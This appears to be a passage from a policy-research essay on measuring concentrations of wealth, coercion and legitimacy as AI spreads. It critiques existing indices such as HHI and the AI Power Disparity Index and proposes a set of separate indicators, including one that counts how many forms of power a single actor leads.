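Christian von Haldenwang, a German development researcher, notes that legitimacy is particularly difficult to measure in fragile and changing countries, where it is critical. Fear may also lead people to hide their opposition in surveys. A list experiment can protect them. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus "I support the government". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, about 60% support the government, and hardly anyone has had to reveal an opinion. *Do Chinese Citizens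 Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, found that support for the Communist Party was above 90% when people were asked directly, but between 50% and 70% in list experiments.

List experiments need large samples, and they work only if respondents believe nobody can trace their answers. That will be harder to believe if AI monitors their phones. List experiments also can't show whether a ruler's own AI produced the opinions they uncover.

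*Conceptualizing and measuring support for democracy* (Claassen, 2024) cites a concern that the word "democracy" attracts uncritical approval, and asks about specific rights and institutions instead. Polls about AI companies have a related problem because they mostly ask about trust, which is a kind of public standing. A survey could measure legitimacy instead by asking whether people would accept a company's final decision on their benefits claim, and whether they think the company has the right to make that decision.

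V-Dem, a research project on democracy, relies heavily on ratings by country experts, who may have less to fear than ordinary citizens. Among other things, the experts rate how far a government justifies itself by its performance, its leader, the law or an ideology. These ratings measure what a government claims, whether or not citizens believe it. V-Dem publishes each expert's ratings, so researchers can see how much the experts disagree.

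**Behaviour.** Obedience is harder to fake than a survey answer, but it doesn't prove legitimacy, because people may obey from fear or habit as well as belief. How they behave when enforcement weakens is a better test. If a tax office announced that it would audit nobody in ten randomly chosen towns, continued payment there would be much stronger evidence of legitimacy than payment elsewhere. A government whose AI inspectors checked everyone all the time would never get this evidence.

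A national average can also hide large differences between regions. Lamb (2005) gives the example of Sudan, whose central government treated the north less oppressively than the south and west. If 90% of people in one half of a country accepted the government and 10% in the other half did, the average would be 50%, far from the level in either half.

### What separate indices miss

Suppose researchers could express wealth, coercive capacity and legitimacy as shares, and that in each form one actor had 60% and two others had 20%. The HHI would be 60² + 20² + 20², or 4,400, every time. The three numbers would be identical whether one actor led everywhere or three actors led one form each:

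| | Wealth | Coercion | Legitimacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One leader** | | | | |
| Actor A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Actor B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Actor C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Three leaders** | | | | |
| Actor A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Actor B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| Actor C | 20% | 20% | 60% | 33% |

If A leads in wealth, coercive capacity and legitimacy, A can pay for an army, command it and expect people to accept the result. If A leads only in wealth, B in coercive capacity and C in legitimacy, A still has to contend with B's soldiers and with what C's followers will tolerate. A regulator who looked only at the three concentration indices could not tell these societies apart.

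An HHI calculated from each actor's average share across the three forms would distinguish the two cases. It is 4,400 when one actor leads all three forms and 3,333 when a different actor leads each. But averaging gives a percentage point of wealth the same weight as a percentage point of force. Counting how many forms the same actor leads is simpler and avoids this problem, giving three in the first case and one in the second.

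The count can still be too low. If B and C always act together, they are really one actor that leads two forms. And if A, B and C all depend on AI from the same supplier, that supplier might be able to halt all three without leading any form itself.

### Why one total misleads

It is tempting to combine everything into one score for each actor. Suppose researchers rate three actors from 0 to 10, and then try three sets of weights. When one form counts for 60%, the other two count for 20% each:

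| Actor | Wealth | Coercion | Legitimacy | Equal weights | Wealth 60% | Legitimacy 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4.7 | **6.4** | 4.4 |
| Defence ministry | 3 | 9 | 5 | **5.7** | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Religious body | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | **6.0** |

Each actor comes first under one set of weights, although nothing about the actors has changed. The weights don't have to be extreme. If the other two forms count equally, the developer overtakes the ministry once wealth counts for more than about 43% of the total, and the religious body overtakes the ministry once legitimacy counts for more than about 53%. Someone who already believed that AI companies were the main danger could easily choose weights that put the developer first.

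Kitchen argues that no set of weights is correct, because forms of power share no common unit. An economist can add factories to farms because both have a price, but nobody can say how many tanks equal a court's reputation. He thinks a total would be less of a problem if actors could easily convert one form into another or used all their power for a single purpose, but that neither is true. Analysts therefore choose the weights more or less arbitrarily, then check whether the ranking looks plausible. He accepts totals within a narrow field such as finance, where everything has a price, but doubts that even an army's ships, aircraft and cyber weapons should be combined into one number without some account of the war they are meant for.

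Precise-looking totals can also rest on weak data. Kitchen mentions that Nigeria's official GDP figure rose 89% overnight in 2014, when statisticians updated how they calculated it. The country's score on many formulas for national power would have almost doubled as a result.

His argument would be weaker in the situation that people most want to prevent, where wealth and coercive capacity both come to depend on control of AI labour. A single index would be most accurate then, because an actor's share of that labour might fairly summarise most of its power, though not its legitimacy.

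### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose an index designed for AI. They think it makes little sense to give an actor one number for its power over everyone, so they start with pairs of actors. For each pair they use four elements from Dahl:

- **Bases** are the resources that A can draw on, such as money, data, computing power or expertise.
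- **Means** are the ways A uses them, such as funding research or passing a law.
- **Scope** is the set of B's actions that A can affect.
- **Degree** is Dahl's *M*, the change A makes in the probability of each of those actions.

They would also record what each side gives up because of the influence. Suppose a technology company funds a university department. The company's bases of influence are money and computing power, and its means are research grants. The scope of its influence includes which topics the department studies. If the funding raises the chance that the department drops a critical project from 5% to 30%, the degree of influence is 0.25.

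The proposal covers four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It offers only a few concrete indicators. One is the number of press releases an actor issues, which is meant to indicate its means of influencing the political agenda. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this number doesn't show whether the actor decides what the media emphasise.

To choose the rest, they recommend a process based on the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round the organisers summarise the answers, and participants can revise their own. The process ends when the answers stop changing much. Anonymity is important because a professor, for example, might not want to contradict the company that funds her work. An open discussion would come first, to check whether the whole approach is sensible. The organisers would find participants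 through their own contacts, then add people from groups those contacts missed.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that a Delphi study on AI can be large, since 272 experts took part. But it ranked risks, which is easier than measuring who has power over whom. One comment in it also shows why relying on experts for facts is risky. It claims that the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, had roughly quadrupled in five years to 38%, but their share was already more than a quarter five years earlier.

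Kim and colleagues' paper covers only the theoretical framework for their index, the first of ten steps that the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommend for building one. It gives no scores, and no finished version of the index seems to have appeared by November 2026.

Building the table would take a lot of work. Four groups have 12 one-way relationships, and scoring each on six dimensions takes 72 entries. But treating the technology sector as one group would hide any concentration within it. If ten technology companies were counted separately, as Kim and colleagues suggest they might be, there would be 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries, many of which would be guesses.

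A more basic problem is that Kim and colleagues limit the index to power that one actor exercises over another. A company that could switch off a ministry's AI, but had never threatened to, might score very low. This is a serious gap because the danger consists largely of unused capacity.

Kim and colleagues defend an index by pointing to the Human Development Index, which led governments to pay attention to health and education as well as income. Kitchen worries that officials will instead pursue the number and forget what it was meant to measure. His example is the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon used counts of enemy dead to judge its progress. The risk is smaller if the index keeps its dimensions separate, which Kim and colleagues mostly favour.

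*Measuring What Matters* (2025) goes further with a related index, presenting pilot scores for AI providers on participation, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. These scores describe how a company governs itself, so a very powerful company could do well on all four. But the index's treatment of missing evidence is worth copying. Suppose reviewers look for ten good practices at a company, confirm four, rule out two and find no evidence on the other four. They can report that the company follows at least 40% of the practices and 67% of those they could check, and that they could check only six of the ten.

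### Domhoff's four signs of power

Domhoff treats power as a trait that nobody can observe directly, like magnetism or friendliness. Researchers have to infer it from signs, each of which is sometimes wrong. He uses four:

| Question | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Wealth, income, health and length of life | Powerful people may let others share the benefits |
| Who governs? | Who holds important positions | Some office-holders have no real power |
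| Who wins? | Whose side prevails in disputes over policy | Parts of the decision may stay secret |
| Who has a reputation for power? | Interviews with well-informed people | Publicity can make someone look more powerful than they are |

Interviewers find out who has a reputation for power by asking knowledgeable people to name the most powerful people they know of, then interviewing those people, and continuing until no new names come up. Domhoff suggests that differences in death rates, including those of infants, may be the most sensitive evidence of who benefits, because nobody wants to die or lose a child. He thinks who wins is the sign closest to the definition of power, but also the hardest to use accurately.

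He wants researchers to use all four because their errors come from different sources and should partly cancel out. A study is most convincing when all four identify the same group. Campbell and Fiske recommended this approach, convergent validity with different methods, and it is a better safeguard than a long list of similar survey questions.

But Domhoff's signs can disagree even when all of them are accurate, because different actors may hold different forms of power. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, Anthropic's owners became very rich, officials held the positions that mattered, and each side won something. If one group had held every form of power, the signs should have agreed. They are therefore a good check on whether one group dominates overall, but less useful for finding out which form of power it has. They would also be hard to apply to an AI adviser,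 which holds no office and takes no public side.

### A usable set of indicators

Each form needs its own indicator, and none of the existing indices is good enough to adopt unchanged. A government or research institute could start with these:

| What to measure | Indicator | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | HHI for ownership and for votes in AI, chip and cloud companies | Hidden owners, and control through contracts |
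| Coercive capacity | The fewest people who could seize the capital, and the fewest who could stop them | Secret backdoors |
| Goal-achieving capacity | Time and cost to complete a standard set of projects | Abilities that the projects don't test |
| Legitimacy | Share of people who say an actor has the right to decide a named matter, from direct questions and list experiments, by region and group | Whether the actor's own AI produced the belief |
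| Overlap | The largest number of forms that one actor leads, or in which it could halt the leader | Secret cooperation between actors |

The overlap measure needs a definition of "could halt" that auditors can check. An actor might qualify if it could withdraw something that the leader depends on and couldn't replace within 90 days. Where evidence is missing, the institute should publish a range instead of a single figure.

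The overlap indicator could show a change that the others would not. Suppose the richest company in a country is an AI developer, the army has most of the weapons, and people recognise the courts' right to settle disputes. The developer leads only in wealth, so the overlap is one. Over five years the army and the courts come to rely on its models, and neither could replace them within 90 days. The developer may be no richer, the army may need as many people as before, and opinion of the courts may not have changed. But the overlap has risen to three, and the government could still respond by paying for a second supplier.
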